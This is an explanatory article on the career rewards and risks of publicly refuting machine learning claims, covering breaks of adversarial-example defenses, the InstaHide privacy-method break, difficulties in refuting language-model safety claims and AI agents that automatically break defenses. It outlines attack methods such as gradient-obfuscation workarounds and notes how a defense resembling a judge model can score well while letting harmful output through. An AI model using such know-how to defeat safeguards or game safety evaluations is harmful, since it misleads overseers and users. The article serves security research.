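# Reputational rewards for publicly refuting claims in machine learning research

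## What a researcher gains and risks by refuting a published claim

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data, publish many thousands of papers a year. Most papers make a claim, such as that a new method beats the old ones or that a technique keeps people's data private. Companies that build AI systems also make public claims about what their systems can do and how safe they are. Some of these claims are wrong. Reviewers have a few weeks to vet a paper and do not normally rerun its experiments, so other researchers have to find most of the mistakes afterwards, usually without pay. They can hope to gain reputation, which in this field leads to citations, prizes and job offers, but the people they contradict may ignore them, resent them or even sue.

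### Refutations, critiques and reproductions

A *refutation* is public work showing that a published claim is false, or that the evidence for it does not support it. *Critique* is a wider category that also includes challenges to a paper's assumptions, methods or interpretation. The difference matters when every number in the original paper is right. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), which calls for machine learning conferences to open a track for such work, gives the example of "model collapse". Several well-known papers predicted that AI models would degrade quickly once they were trained on earlier models' output. The prediction depended on the assumption that each new model would be trained only on the output of the model before it. Later researchers mixed real data back in and found little or no degradation. They accepted the original calculations but challenged the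 assumption, which few real developers would satisfy.

A *reproduction* is an independent attempt to obtain a paper's reported result, whatever the outcome. A successful reproduction does not settle whether the paper's claim is true. Some prominent papers reported that artificial networks trained to track their own position spontaneously develop patterns of activity found in the mammalian brain. Schaeffer and co-authors later argued that the patterns appeared because the researchers had subtly built them in. Someone could have rerun the original code and obtained the patterns without learning why they appeared.

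A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Its *safety claims* are its public statements that a model or safeguard keeps some risk below a stated level. The developer describes these claims and the tests behind them in a *system card*, a document it publishes with the model.

### How credit works in machine learning

In most sciences a researcher's standing rests on journal articles, but in computer science the most prestigious outlets are often conferences. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) lists NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML as the three with the most impact in AI. Volunteers score the submitted papers, and the organisers accept some of them. Competition for attention is severe. NeurIPS received 3,240 submissions in 2017 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences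 via the Isotonic Mechanism* (Wen, Su and colleagues, 2026). A best-paper award is one way to stand out, and Wen and colleagues write that these awards significantly affect careers.

Where a paper appears also affects how often people cite it. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) compares papers at general machine learning conferences with the most similar papers at specialist language processing conferences, and finds that the papers at general conferences get about 75 percent more citations. The gap is about 118 percent when both papers come from the same author, so the authors' fame cannot fully explain it. The same refutation can therefore get many more or far fewer citations depending on which conference accepts it.

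Employers pay attention to acceptances as well. ICLR makes its rejected papers and their review scores public, which allowed Miserocchi and colleagues to compare accepted authors with rejected authors whose papers had scored about as well and whose careers had looked alike. They followed some eighteen thousand people who first submitted between 2017 and 2020. An acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. That is a big effect, considering that only about 11 percent of computer science PhD graduates were joining those firms by 2020. It was largest for students and postdocs. (Among students, men with an accepted paper moved to the firms, while women moved to tenure-track university posts.)

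These figures cover accepted papers of every kind. There is no obvious reason for a recruiter to value a refutation at a top conference less than another paper of the same standing. The researcher is more likely to have trouble getting the refutation accepted.

### The priority rule

Sociologists and philosophers of science call the general pattern the *priority rule*. Credit goes to whoever is first with something new, as the sociologist Robert Merton documented in 1957. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, divides the rule into four parts. The first discoverer gets the reward, and runners-up get little or nothing. The reward is mainly prestige among peers, and money matters far less. Prestige comes as prizes, promotion or having a discovery named after the discoverer. Since the twentieth century, scientists have established priority through peer-reviewed publication, and better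 journals and more citations bring more prestige.

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens defends the priority rule, which credits only the first to make a discovery. He argues that it spreads researchers across projects in the way that benefits society most. If several teams pursue the same vaccine by different routes, society gains a great deal from the first vaccine and, on Strevens's assumption, nothing from the second. Crediting only the winner draws more people to the routes most likely to succeed. But each scientist's share of the credit shrinks as a route gets crowded, so some will still choose a less promising route with fewer people on it, which is useful if the most promising one fails.

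Romero objects that all this assumes the winner's finding is real. Peer reviewers can check whether an experiment used sound methods, but they do not repeat it, so a scientist can receive the full reward for a result that nobody else can reproduce. He cites the biotechnology firm Amgen, which tried to replicate 53 landmark studies in early-stage cancer research and succeeded with only 11 percent. The studies that failed to replicate had about as many citations as those that did replicate.

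Researchers have little incentive to check each other's results. A successful replication (the usual word for a reproduction in the experimental sciences) brings little credit, because the result is no longer new. A failed one in theory makes the replicator the first to prove somebody wrong, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher suggested that this should be quite attractive when the target is famous. But Romero argues that in practice a failure to find an effect is hard to publish. The usual statistical tests can show that an effect is present but are poor at showing that it is absent, and editors prefer new results. His main case is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported evidence that people can sense the future. Three laboratories repeated one of Bem's experiments and found no effect. The journal that had published Bem rejected their paper because it did not accept direct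 replications, whether successful or not, and a second journal gave the same reason.

Economics looks somewhat different. For *Incentives for Replication in Economics*, Galiani, Gertler and Romero (2017) surveyed 204 editors at eleven leading journals, and 43 percent answered. All who answered said they would in principle publish a replication that overturned the original result, but only 29 percent would consider one that confirmed it. The reward for checking a result therefore depends on what the checker finds, which tempts them to find fault. The reward may also be smaller than the editors' answers suggest. A development charity, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, paid about $25,000 each for replications of influential studies. Of the twenty completed, seven overturned some of the original results. When Galiani and colleagues wrote, one of those seven had appeared in a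 peer-reviewed journal, and none of the other thirteen had.

Merton counted "organized scepticism" among the basic norms of science, and he thought that science rewards people who follow its norms, as *The reward system of science* recounts. There is little evidence that it rewards scepticism. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2023), in *Do Economists Replicate?*, searched leading economics journals for replications in Merton's sceptical spirit, which they call "policing replications", and found few. *The Division of Replication Labor* (2022) describes the same gap in the behavioural, social and biomedical sciences, where checking is nobody's explicit job and nobody gets credit for it.

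There is less systematic evidence for machine learning, and Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they rely partly on anecdote, but their anecdotes fit the pattern. One researcher noticed that a new training method looked better than the standard one only because its inventors had tuned the standard one badly. He said so on Twitter but never wrote it up because he thought the field would not value the paper. A critique of a well-known 2019 paper appeared in *Distill*, a respected but small online journal, and has about 2 percent as many citations as the paper it criticises.

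### The critic's choice as a sum

A simple formula helps in comparing one target with another. For a researcher who is deciding whether to try to refute a claim,

expected gain = pV − K − qL

Here p is the chance that the refutation succeeds and people believe it, V is the credit it would then bring, K is the work it takes, q is the chance of retaliation, and L is the loss retaliation would cause. V, K and L are in the same units, such as weeks of a researcher's time.

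Belief belongs in p because even when a refutation is correct, reviewers may not care about the paper under attack or, less often, may have ties to its authors. Schaeffer and colleagues report both problems. K depends heavily on what the original authors release. Galiani and colleagues examined 203 recent economics papers that used unrestricted data, and could reproduce the final tables from the raw data without major repairs to the code for only 14 percent of them. The retaliation behind q and L can be as mild as an angry reply. Galiani and colleagues quote several such replies from economists whose work came under review, including a complaint about a report's "unnecessarily aggressive tone" from Galiani's own response to a replication of his work.

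The numbers below are invented. They compare a published defense (a method its authors say protects a model or data against a specified kind of attack) with a developer's safety claim.

| | Published defense with open code | Safety claim that outsiders cannot test |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of success and belief | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| V, credit | 20 | 60 |
| K, work | 4 | 20 |
| q, chance of retaliation | 0.05 | 0.2 |
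| L, cost of retaliation | 10 | 30 |
| pV − K − qL | 16 − 4 − 0.5 = 11.5 | 6 − 20 − 6 = −20 |

Refuting the safety claim would earn three times as much credit, but a researcher who cares only about credit should still not attempt it. At these odds, V would have to reach 260, more than four times its already high value, to bring the total up to zero. A firm promise not to retaliate (q = 0) would raise the total only to −14. If outsiders had enough access to run proper tests, so that p rose to 0.5 and K fell to 10, the total would be 14, and the safety claim would be the better target of the two.

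The formula leaves a lot out. Even if the total is positive, the researcher might gain more by spending the same weeks on something new. L is probably larger for a student than for a tenured professor. And many people refute claims because the error annoys them or because they think it is dangerous, regardless of the total.

The sum leaves out the value to the public. If nobody used the defense while millions of people depended on the safety claim being true, the totals would still be 11.5 and −20. Public importance can affect them only indirectly, by making other researchers more impressed and so raising V.

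Heesen (2018), in *Why the Reward Structure of Science Makes Reproducibility Problems Inevitable*, found a similar gap on the side of the people who make the original claims. In his model a scientist decides how sure to be of a result before publishing it. Write r for that confidence. More confidence takes more time, so the rate at which the scientist finishes papers, λ(r), falls as r rises. Reviewers accept a sound result with probability β and an unsound one with probability α. If a sound paper brings credit c₁ and an unsound one c₂, the scientist's expected credit per unit of time is

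λ(r) × [βr c₁ + α(1 − r) c₂]

The benefit to society has the same form, with social values v₁ and v₂ in place of the credits. Heesen sets v₁ equal to c₁ but assumes that v₂ is lower than c₂, because an unsound paper misleads others and may go on collecting citations for its author. He proves that the level of confidence that maximises credit is lower than the level that is best for society, except in some special cases where the two are equal.

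We can illustrate the size of the effect with λ(r) = 1 − r², a curve that Heesen uses as an example, and these invented values: β = 0.8, α = 0.4, c₁ = v₁ = 1, c₂ = 0.5 and v₂ = −0.5. The scientist who wants credit publishes when about 48 percent sure, although it would be best for society to wait until the scientist is about 65 percent sure.

So other people bear most of the harm from an author's wrong claim and get most of the benefit when a critic refutes it. Heesen suggests that authors would bear more of the harm if people who hire and promote scientists knew which of a candidate's results had failed, but they can know this only if someone has refuted those results. Refuting a claim also helps deter other authors from publishing wrong ones, and the critic gets no credit for that.

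### Claims that nobody can refute

A researcher can refute a claim only if it is definite enough to be false. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in 2020 that InstaHide, a privacy method, came with no definition of privacy, writing that "defining an attack necessarily requires a definition to break", in a passage that Schaeffer and colleagues quote. If a paper claims only that "this method protects your photographs", its authors can answer any attack by saying that they meant a weaker attacker or a worse kind of leak. Suppose the paper instead claims that someone with the protected files and one day on an ordinary computer can recover no more than one photograph in a hundred. A critic who recovers five in a hundred in an afternoon has refuted that claim, with little room for dispute.

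The same is true of a refutation that attacks only the evidence, because the critic has to know what the evidence was supposed to establish. A developer might write that a model adds "little" risk of helping someone make a weapon. Until the developer specifies how much is little, for which users and compared with what other sources of help, a critic can fairly call the statement uninformative but cannot show that it is false. In the formula, vagueness pushes p towards zero however skilled the critic is. Vagueness does not necessarily hurt the author, since InstaHide won second place in the Bell Labs Prize, according to Carlini's title.

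## Breaking defenses against adversarial examples

Research on adversarial examples contains many claims specific enough to refute, and the people who refute them have benefited professionally. An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a picture and the model is an image classifier, which gives each picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". An attacker can change the pixels in a picture of a cat by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier will label it a truck. By 2018, researchers had posted more than 200 papers on defenses against such attacks, according to *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018).

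### Why a break settles the matter

A defense paper normally comes with a *threat model*, which sets out what the attacker knows and may do. A white-box attacker has full access to the classifier and the defense, while a black-box attacker has to manage without seeing inside. The threat model also limits how far the attacker may change the picture. Let x be the original picture, y its correct label, f the classifier and ε the limit. An altered picture x′ is a successful attack if

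|x′ⱼ − xⱼ| ≤ ε for every pixel value j, and f(x′) ≠ y

A common limit is ε = 8/255. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each one by up to 8. Researchers who propose a defense then report its *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack.

Anyone can check a break of a defense against adversarial examples by subtracting the original image from the altered one, confirming that no pixel value has changed by more than the allowed amount, and running the classifier. Before a break, researchers can argue indefinitely about whether a new defense should work, and its developers can point to every existing attack it has stopped. A break leaves much less to argue about, even if nobody yet agrees on why the defense failed.

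The burdens on the two sides are also unequal, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out. The critic needs one method of attack that works, while the defender has to show that none can. (One misread picture is not enough. A defense with a claimed robust accuracy of 50 percent can fail on half the pictures and still meet its claim, so the critic has to bring the accuracy over the whole test set clearly below the claimed figure.)

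The attacks that count are *adaptive attacks*, which the critic designs with knowledge of the particular defense. Carlini explains why with a toy cipher. Suppose the cipher moves every letter forward 13 places, and a codebreaker reads it by moving them back 13. If the designer switches to 14 places, the codebreaker's old method fails, but the new cipher is no more secure. Similarly, a defense can stop every published attack and still be useless against an attacker who has read the paper describing it. Carlini estimated that the defenses in well over half of the 200 papers already worked against attackers who could not adapt, so another such defense adds very little.

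### The 2018 study

Thirteen papers accepted at ICLR in 2018 proposed defenses, according to talk slides by Athalye and colleagues. Nine claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. Athalye and his co-authors tested all nine, each under the threat model its authors had chosen, and found that seven shared a flaw.

The flaw has to do with how strong attacks search. The attacker starts from the original picture and takes many small steps. At each step the attacker computes the gradient, which shows how the classifier's error would change if each pixel value changed slightly, and then moves the picture in the direction that raises the error:

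xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

L measures the error, α is the step size, and Proj trims the picture back inside the limit ε. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the attacker usually has a picture that the classifier gets wrong. But the search fails if the gradient is missing or misleading. Some of the seven defenses put the picture through an operation that has no gradient. Others added randomness, which changed the gradient's direction each time, or used a chain of computation so long that the gradient became uselessly large or small. Athalye and colleagues called all of these *obfuscated gradients*. Pictures that fool the classifier still existed, and the defenses had only made them harder to find with this search.

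Where an operation had no gradient, the critics used the gradient of a smooth function that behaves much like it. They averaged over any randomness in a defense, and they restated the search problem to avoid long chains of computation. They broke six defenses completely, reducing robust accuracy to between 0 and 9 percent, and broke a seventh partly, reducing it to 55 percent.

The two defenses without the flaw both used *adversarial training*, in which the developer trains the classifier to label adversarial examples correctly. One, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, kept a robust accuracy of 47 percent, and Athalye and colleagues did not dispute its claims.

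They also published a list of warning signs that a reviewer could check for without running any code. For instance, an attacker who may change the picture without limit should always succeed, since they could replace the cat with a truck. If a paper reports that such an attacker sometimes fails, the attack it used is not working properly, and its other results are weak evidence that the defense works.

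The study won a best-paper award at ICML 2018. Carlini writes that the award came with a second talk at the conference, which he used to teach people how to test defenses.

### The 2020 study

Two years later, Carlini expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved. To check, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen recent defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. One of the colleagues was Mądry, whose own defense had survived in 2018. The team chose only defenses that ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS had accepted and that clearly illustrated some idea. If they expected two defenses to fail in the same way, they tested only one. They reported every defense they had initially selected, so the total does not leave out any failed attacks.

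Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses, and most turned out to be no more accurate than an undefended classifier. Almost no defense papers tried adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and by 2020 nearly all did, including ten of these thirteen. But the attempts were weak, and often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defense without changing it to suit the new one. Tramèr and colleagues did better using only tools already in the literature.

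Carlini (2020), in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, said that the defenses had failed in basically the same way as earlier ones. Many had again just made the gradient hard to follow. This worried him because the authors knew about the problem and had argued at length in their papers that their defenses did not have it. The failures described in the study itself are slightly more varied. It lists six recurring themes, and no single attack would have broken all thirteen defenses. In one theme, the authors' own attack optimized a quantity that was a poor guide to success, so even a perfect search would have failed.

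Tramèr and colleagues showed that the reported accuracies were too high and that the tests behind them were inadequate. They did not say that the underlying ideas were worthless, but they did say that anyone claiming they have value needs a strong adaptive test.

### Why broken defenses keep getting accepted

Carlini offers three explanations. Testing a defense properly is hard, especially for people from machine learning who are not used to thinking like an attacker. Too few reviewers can tell a good test from a bad one. Finally, the most recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between fifty and a hundred defense papers, so a few were bound to get past reviewers with no experience of attacks.

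Carlini's remaining explanation is incentives. Somebody who has spent six months building a defense has no reason to try hard to break it, because success would leave them with a negative result that no conference wants. Carlini does not think anyone sets out to test badly, but good tests take time, and busy authors will not spend it on work that can only hurt them. Reviewers make this worse by preferring defenses that claim high accuracy against every kind of attacker. Carlini says good papers with narrower claims get rejected, and that "basically any paper that claims strong results on all threat models" is wrong.

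Heesen's model describes this situation, in which the author keeps most of the credit for an unsound paper and other people bear the harm. There is little sign that unsound papers became less common after 2018, as we might expect if refutations deterred them. IEEE S&P, one of the top computer security conferences, published a defense in 2023 that Carlini then broke completely. It accepted another in 2024, and Carlini (2024) reports in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that changing one line of the defense's test code reduced its accuracy to 0 percent. He adds that the defense paper's own figures already contained evidence that something was wrong.

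A few defenses have held up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) names adversarial training, which still works but becomes hard to use on large models and lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. It also names defenses with a mathematical guarantee, but the guarantee typically covers only changes even smaller than the ones people fail to notice. Critics have therefore taught the field a good deal about which defenses work, but they have not much improved the average new defense.

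### What the critics gained

In the terms of the formula pV − K − qL, image-classifier defenses are close to an ideal target. The chance of success and belief, p, was very high. Carlini writes that the thirteen breaks took the four authors two months. Even if all four had worked on nothing else, that comes to less than three weeks of one person's time per defense, so K was small. Access was easy too, since every one of the thirteen defense teams had released its code or supplied it on request. Retaliation was rare: Tramèr and colleagues wrote to all the teams before publishing, and twelve of the thirteen accepted that the attacks worked. The thirteenth did not reply. (Some later targets have reacted much less calmly.)

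The credit, V, was large. Paper Digest's *Most Influential ICML 2018 Paper* (2026) ranks the Athalye study third by citations among papers from the 2018 conference. AMiner, a database of researchers, lists 47,310 citations for Carlini across 135 papers.

Not all of this recognition is a reward for refuting claims. The 2018 study introduced a technique that substitutes a smooth function's gradient where a defense has none, and by 2020 Tramèr and colleagues had listed it among the common ways to attack a defense. Anyone who tests a new defense with that technique has a reason to cite the study, whether or not they care about the seven defenses it broke. Carlini's total likewise covers everything he has published.

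His *List of Publications* shows some of the kinds of work that win prizes. Two of his papers won best-paper awards at ICML in 2024. One was the first to show that outsiders could recover part of a commercial language model. The other, a critique in the wider sense, argued that models trained on personal data from the web should not count as "private" just because the data was publicly available. He also shared a Distinguished Paper award at the USENIX Security conference in 2023 for a better way to measure how much private data a model leaks.

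Two other papers from 2023 only examine one published claim each. One breaks the 2023 IEEE S&P defense, and the other argues that a paper with an Outstanding Paper award from ICML 2022 had not shown what it claimed about privacy. The list gives only a preprint server for each, with no conference or journal. Perhaps the authors never submitted them anywhere. Still, the pattern fits the priority rule, under which a refutation earns the most credit when it also contains something new. The 2020 study is a partial exception, since NeurIPS accepted it although its attacks used only familiar tools. But it had thirteen targets, and its authors presented it as a guide to method.

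The researchers' careers also look good, though it is hard to say how much the refutations contributed. Carlini finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2018 and went to Google Brain, then to Google DeepMind. His slides for the ICML talk already list Google Brain as his employer, so the prize probably did not get him the job. Florian Tramèr was at Stanford when he led the 2020 study and is now at ETH Zurich, where he is the senior author on much of the later work. Anish Athalye was at MIT when he led the 2018 study, but he did not co-write the 2020 study or the group's later papers on breaking defenses. All three were evidently able researchers who might have done well in any area. We can conclude only that publicly breaking other people's defenses did not stop Carlini or Tramèr from getting excellent positions.

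### A very small number of critics

Few researchers seem to specialize in breaking defenses, despite rewards like these. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) says he has coauthored more attacks on adversarial example defenses than everyone else in the field combined. He calls himself "one of the few people who really wants to spend time breaking things".

Carlini's account of his motives may help explain the shortage of criticism. He attacks systems mainly because he enjoys it, and describes a defense as "just a puzzle waiting to be solved". He also thinks the work is important, since nobody can fix a system without knowing it is broken. He doesn't mention citations or prizes. If most critics are like him, the supply of criticism depends on how many people like this kind of puzzle, and more credit might not increase it much. But credit may matter more to people who have less of it. A doctoral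 student choosing between building a defense and breaking one may reasonably doubt that breaking one will go as well as it did for Carlini.

With so few critics, most defenses are tested only by their authors. The three big machine learning conferences were each receiving fifty to a hundred defense papers per round, or 150 to 300 in total. The 2020 study tested thirteen defenses from a period of about two years. Its selection rules were sensible, but they excluded every defense that a top conference had rejected and every one that seemed too similar to another. If an engineer picks a defense from a minor conference, probably no independent expert has tried to break it.

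Several of the few critics now work for frontier developers. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, lists Carlini as a research scientist at Anthropic. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 study of twelve defenses for language models by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Tramèr at ETH Zurich.

There are reasons not to worry too much about this. Employees of three rival companies coauthored one critical paper, and each company has an interest in exposing the others' mistakes. The prize-winning 2024 paper, which Carlini wrote while at Google, listed Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's ChatGPT among the models at risk. Company staff can also test systems that outsiders cannot access.

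However, none of this shows that an employee would be free to publish a refutation of the employer's own safety claim. The company could fix the problem quietly, delay the paper or ask for softer wording, and the public would have no way of knowing. The employee also has a salary to lose, which makes L much larger than it is for a professor. There is no evidence here that any company has suppressed such a paper, but suppression would probably leave no public evidence. The risk matters more because so few people publish these refutations. When one person has done over half of the public attacks on a class of defenses, a single job offer can noticeably change how independent the criticism is.

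### A refutation that its authors had to correct

Critics make mistakes too. In August 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan published *Ensemble everything everywhere*, which describes a defense that feeds a classifier noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines the evidence from its different layers. They claimed high robust accuracy on two standard sets of small pictures, including 48 percent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred kinds of object. They also found that when an attacker fooled the classifier, the changes to the picture tended to look like the wrong object to people too, which suggested that the classifier recognized objects the way people do.

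In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Carlini and Tramèr replied with *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They said that the defense had the old problem of gradient masking, and that their adaptive attack cut its accuracy from 48 percent to 1 percent on CIFAR-100 and from 62 percent to 4 percent on CIFAR-10.

Fort tried to reproduce the attack with his own code but could not get the same results. He then looked through the critics' private code and, in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), reported that their attack ran in up to twenty rounds. Each round kept its changes within 8/255 of the previous round's result, when it should have measured them from the original picture. The changes could therefore add up to about 8n/255 after n rounds, or 160/255 after twenty, which is twenty times the limit. A picture altered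 that much is visibly full of noise.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had themselves warned in 2018 that fooling a classifier by going outside the threat model is often easy and proves nothing about the defense. When Fort pointed out the error on 10 December, Zhang agreed the same day. Two days later Tramèr wrote publicly that it "was an unfortunate mistake, sorry about that".

In February 2025, the critics admitted the bug and corrected the figures in a revised version of *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They still concluded that the defense is not robust. Fort disagrees about how weak it is. He tested a stronger version of the defense than the critics had, using attacks that stayed within the limit, and measured a robust accuracy of just over 20 percent. He called this figure preliminary. It is far better than 1 percent but less than half of the original 48 percent.

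He also raised an objection that fixing the code would not resolve. He showed a lecture audience two pictures that attackers had altered within the 8/255 limit. The classifier had mistaken a house for a road in one and the sea for a mountain in the other. Given a short list of labels, the audience mostly made the same mistakes. If people also see a road, it is not obvious that the classifier is wrong. Two pictures and one audience are weak evidence, but the objection challenges the scoring system's basic assumption that such small changes never alter what a picture shows.

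Someone found the error, and the critics accepted it, less than three weeks after the first version of the refutation. This was possible because both sides had agreed on a limit of 8/255, and either could measure whether the attack had stayed within it. It also depended on Fort, who had a strong personal reason to check. A reader with no stake in the defense might well have trusted a team with this record, and an author who had moved on to other work might not have bothered to check.

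### Claims about language models are harder to refute

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025), a position paper that Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote, argues that the field has made slow progress on a simple problem and has now moved on to a much harder one. Everyone knew what success meant for image classifiers. A developer may claim that a language model does not produce "harmful" answers, but people disagree about which answers are harmful.

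Attackers also no longer face a limit like the 8/255 bound on pixel changes, since a user can type any text. This makes it easier to get some bad output from a model, but not to refute a claim. If a user types a harmful sentence and gets the model to repeat it, the output is harmful by a literal reading of the rule, but most people would say that nothing has been broken. The critic and the developer can therefore agree on what the model wrote and still disagree about whether the claim is false.

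The success of an attack is also hard to measure. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and these judges make mistakes. Some count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when it is harmless. A defense that contains a filter very similar to the judge would score almost perfectly, but might still let through harmful answers that the judge misses. Developers also often change their models without announcing it, so another researcher who tries to confirm a refutation may be testing a different system.

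Rando and colleagues report some objections to their view. One is that the new problems are messier because they are real, whereas tiny changes to pictures were always something of a toy problem. Another is that stopping a model from ever doing one particular thing might be simpler than getting it to label every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues accept that an attack on a vaguely stated defense can still be valuable if the harm is clear and immediate, but for scientific progress they recommend working on narrower problems with formal definitions.

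If they are right, we can learn less than we would like about frontier developers' safety claims from success with image classifiers. The same critics, with equal skill and reputation, would have a lower p against language models, because even a good attack may not persuade people that the claim was false. A critic who wants reliable credit would do better to stay with image classifiers, even though they matter less to the public.

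### Automating the critics

Testing that takes less human effort might partly make up for the shortage of critics. When Carlini broke the 2023 IEEE S&P defense, GPT-4 wrote all the code, following his instructions. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) ran a more systematic test in *AutoAdvExBench*. They collected published defenses and measured how many of them AI agents could break on their own. ICML selected the paper for an oral presentation.

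In the March 2025 version, the best result was breaking 21 percent of the real defenses. In the July version, a combination of agents broke 37 percent. The agents broke 87 percent of the defenses that resembled homework exercises, but scores on the exercises did not reliably predict scores on the real defenses. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 75 and 79 percent of the exercises, and only 13 and 30 percent of the real defenses. The researchers attributed the lower scores on real defenses to the difficulty of working with real code.

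Models have improved a great deal since July 2025, so 37 percent is best treated as a minimum for what agents can do in 2026. In the *Claudini* experiments, agents also developed algorithms for attacking language models that were stronger than the published ones. Agents can already automate adaptive attacks against more than a third of the defenses in the benchmark, although Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated".

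Automation could change target selection more than anything else discussed so far. If refuting an obscure defense would bring a credit of only 2, and the other invented values from the earlier table stay the same, the total is 1.6 − 4 − 0.5 = −2.9, so nobody driven by credit would bother. If an agent cuts the work from 4 weeks to half a week, the total rises to 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the defense is just worth testing. Much of that half-week would be spent checking the agent's work, including whether it had stayed within the limit on changes to the picture.

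## Disputes over three broken defenses

When Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses in 2020, twelve of the teams accepted the result. Three other attacks that Carlini worked on led to public arguments. The targets were InstaHide, a method for training models on private pictures; Glaze, a tool that artists use to protect their style; and Sabre, the image-classifier defense that IEEE S&P accepted in 2024. Nobody denied for long that the attacks had some effect, but people argued about what the authors had promised, whether the critics should have published and, in Sabre's case, what the defense consisted of.

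### A prize for a broken privacy method

A hospital may want a model that learns from its patients' scans without letting anyone else see them. Huang, Song and colleagues (2020) proposed *InstaHide* for this kind of problem, calling it "a simple encryption of training images". InstaHide rescales pixel values to run from −1 to 1, blends each private picture with several others, then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. The result looks like noise to a person, but a model can still learn from it.

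In *InstaHide Disappointingly Wins Bell Labs Prize, 2nd Place* (2020), Carlini complains that InstaHide came with no definition of privacy and even says it "makes no refutable claims". That is slightly too strong because, as he also points out, the InstaHide paper called the encodings of different pictures "indistinguishable", which has an exact meaning in cryptography. But the evidence was one statistical test and a plot in which the distributions seemed to overlap, so the authors may not have meant the word in its exact sense.

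About four months after the paper began to circulate, the team released a challenge containing 5,000 encoded pictures made from 100 private ones, and anyone could try to recover the originals. Carlini and his co-authors did so within about a week, and their reconstructions were nearly identical to the originals. As Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, they trained a network to recognise which encoded pictures came from the same original, then combined those pictures to reconstruct it. The random signs did not help, because an attacker can ignore them and use only the size of each value, which is the same for 0.7 and −0.7.

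The critics also had to supply the missing definitions. Under one of them, an attacker receives the encoded version of one of two datasets, which differ in a single example, and has to say which dataset it was. Guessing works half the time. They proved that for any encoding that still lets a model learn with at least 51 percent accuracy, under mild conditions, some attacker succeeds with a probability of at least

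1/2 + c/n

where n is the number of examples and c is a constant. That is a tiny advantage when n is large. Cryptographers, however, want the advantage to be exponentially small, and 1/n shrinks much more slowly than that. The proof therefore rules out the strict standard for every method of this kind, while the reconstructions show that InstaHide also fails what the critics call arguably the weakest standard anyone could expect.

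Before the award, the critics sent the InstaHide team a draft on 3 November 2020, a first solution to the challenge on 8 November and the code two days later. That solution exploited a weak random number generator. Carlini writes that they asked about the solution's status on 18 and 30 November and got no reply. In early December, Bell Labs gave InstaHide second place. The prize was worth $50,000 and drew 208 proposals, according to Princeton's announcement, Schultz (2020), *Bell Lab Prize honors Princeton team for method to meld privacy*, which does not mention the attack.

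Carlini published his complaint on 5 December and criticised the authors for not withdrawing their entry. Two days later he added a correction, because the authors had told him that they had shown the attack to the committee, which gave the award anyway. This clears the authors of hiding the attack but makes the committee's decision harder to understand. Carlini recalls that the Bell Labs researcher who presented the award admitted to not understanding why InstaHide was secure, then added that "it works nonetheless". In 2013 Carlini had broken kBouncer, a defense that had won its inventor $200,000 from Microsoft. He did not complain that time, partly because Microsoft had given the prize before the attack came out.

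The team mainly replied that InstaHide was never meant to offer perfect security. Sanjeev Arora, its senior author, wrote that it was not intended as "a mission-critical encryption like RSA", a standard method for protecting data online. Zhao Song, another author, told Schultz that the useful question is how quickly someone can break a system and what happens when they do. That is a reasonable way to think about security, but it requires a stated limit, and Carlini objected that the paper had never mentioned one. He put the cost of the general attack at less than $20 of rented computing, or about 20 cents per private picture.

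The team had conjectured that extracting significant information would take about Nᵏ⁻² steps, where N is the number of pictures in the public collection used for blending and k is the number of pictures in each blend. With a million public pictures and the challenge's k of 6, that would be 10²⁴ steps. *InstaHide Challenge* (2020), the challenge's own page, gives the general attack a running time proportional to the cube of the number of encoded pictures. The challenge had 5,000 of them, and 5,000³ is only about 10¹¹. In slides hosted by Princeton University (2020), the team concedes that the attack "raises some doubts" about the conjecture. It need not concede more, because the conjecture on the slides concerns an attacker who sees only gradients computed from the encoded pictures, whereas the challenge released the encoded pictures themselves. The conjecture also leaves "significant" undefined.

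The team also expected some variants of InstaHide to resist attack. Luo, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Fusion-Denoising Attack on InstaHide with Data Augmentation*, found that one simple change did defeat the original attack, but they then broke the changed version too.

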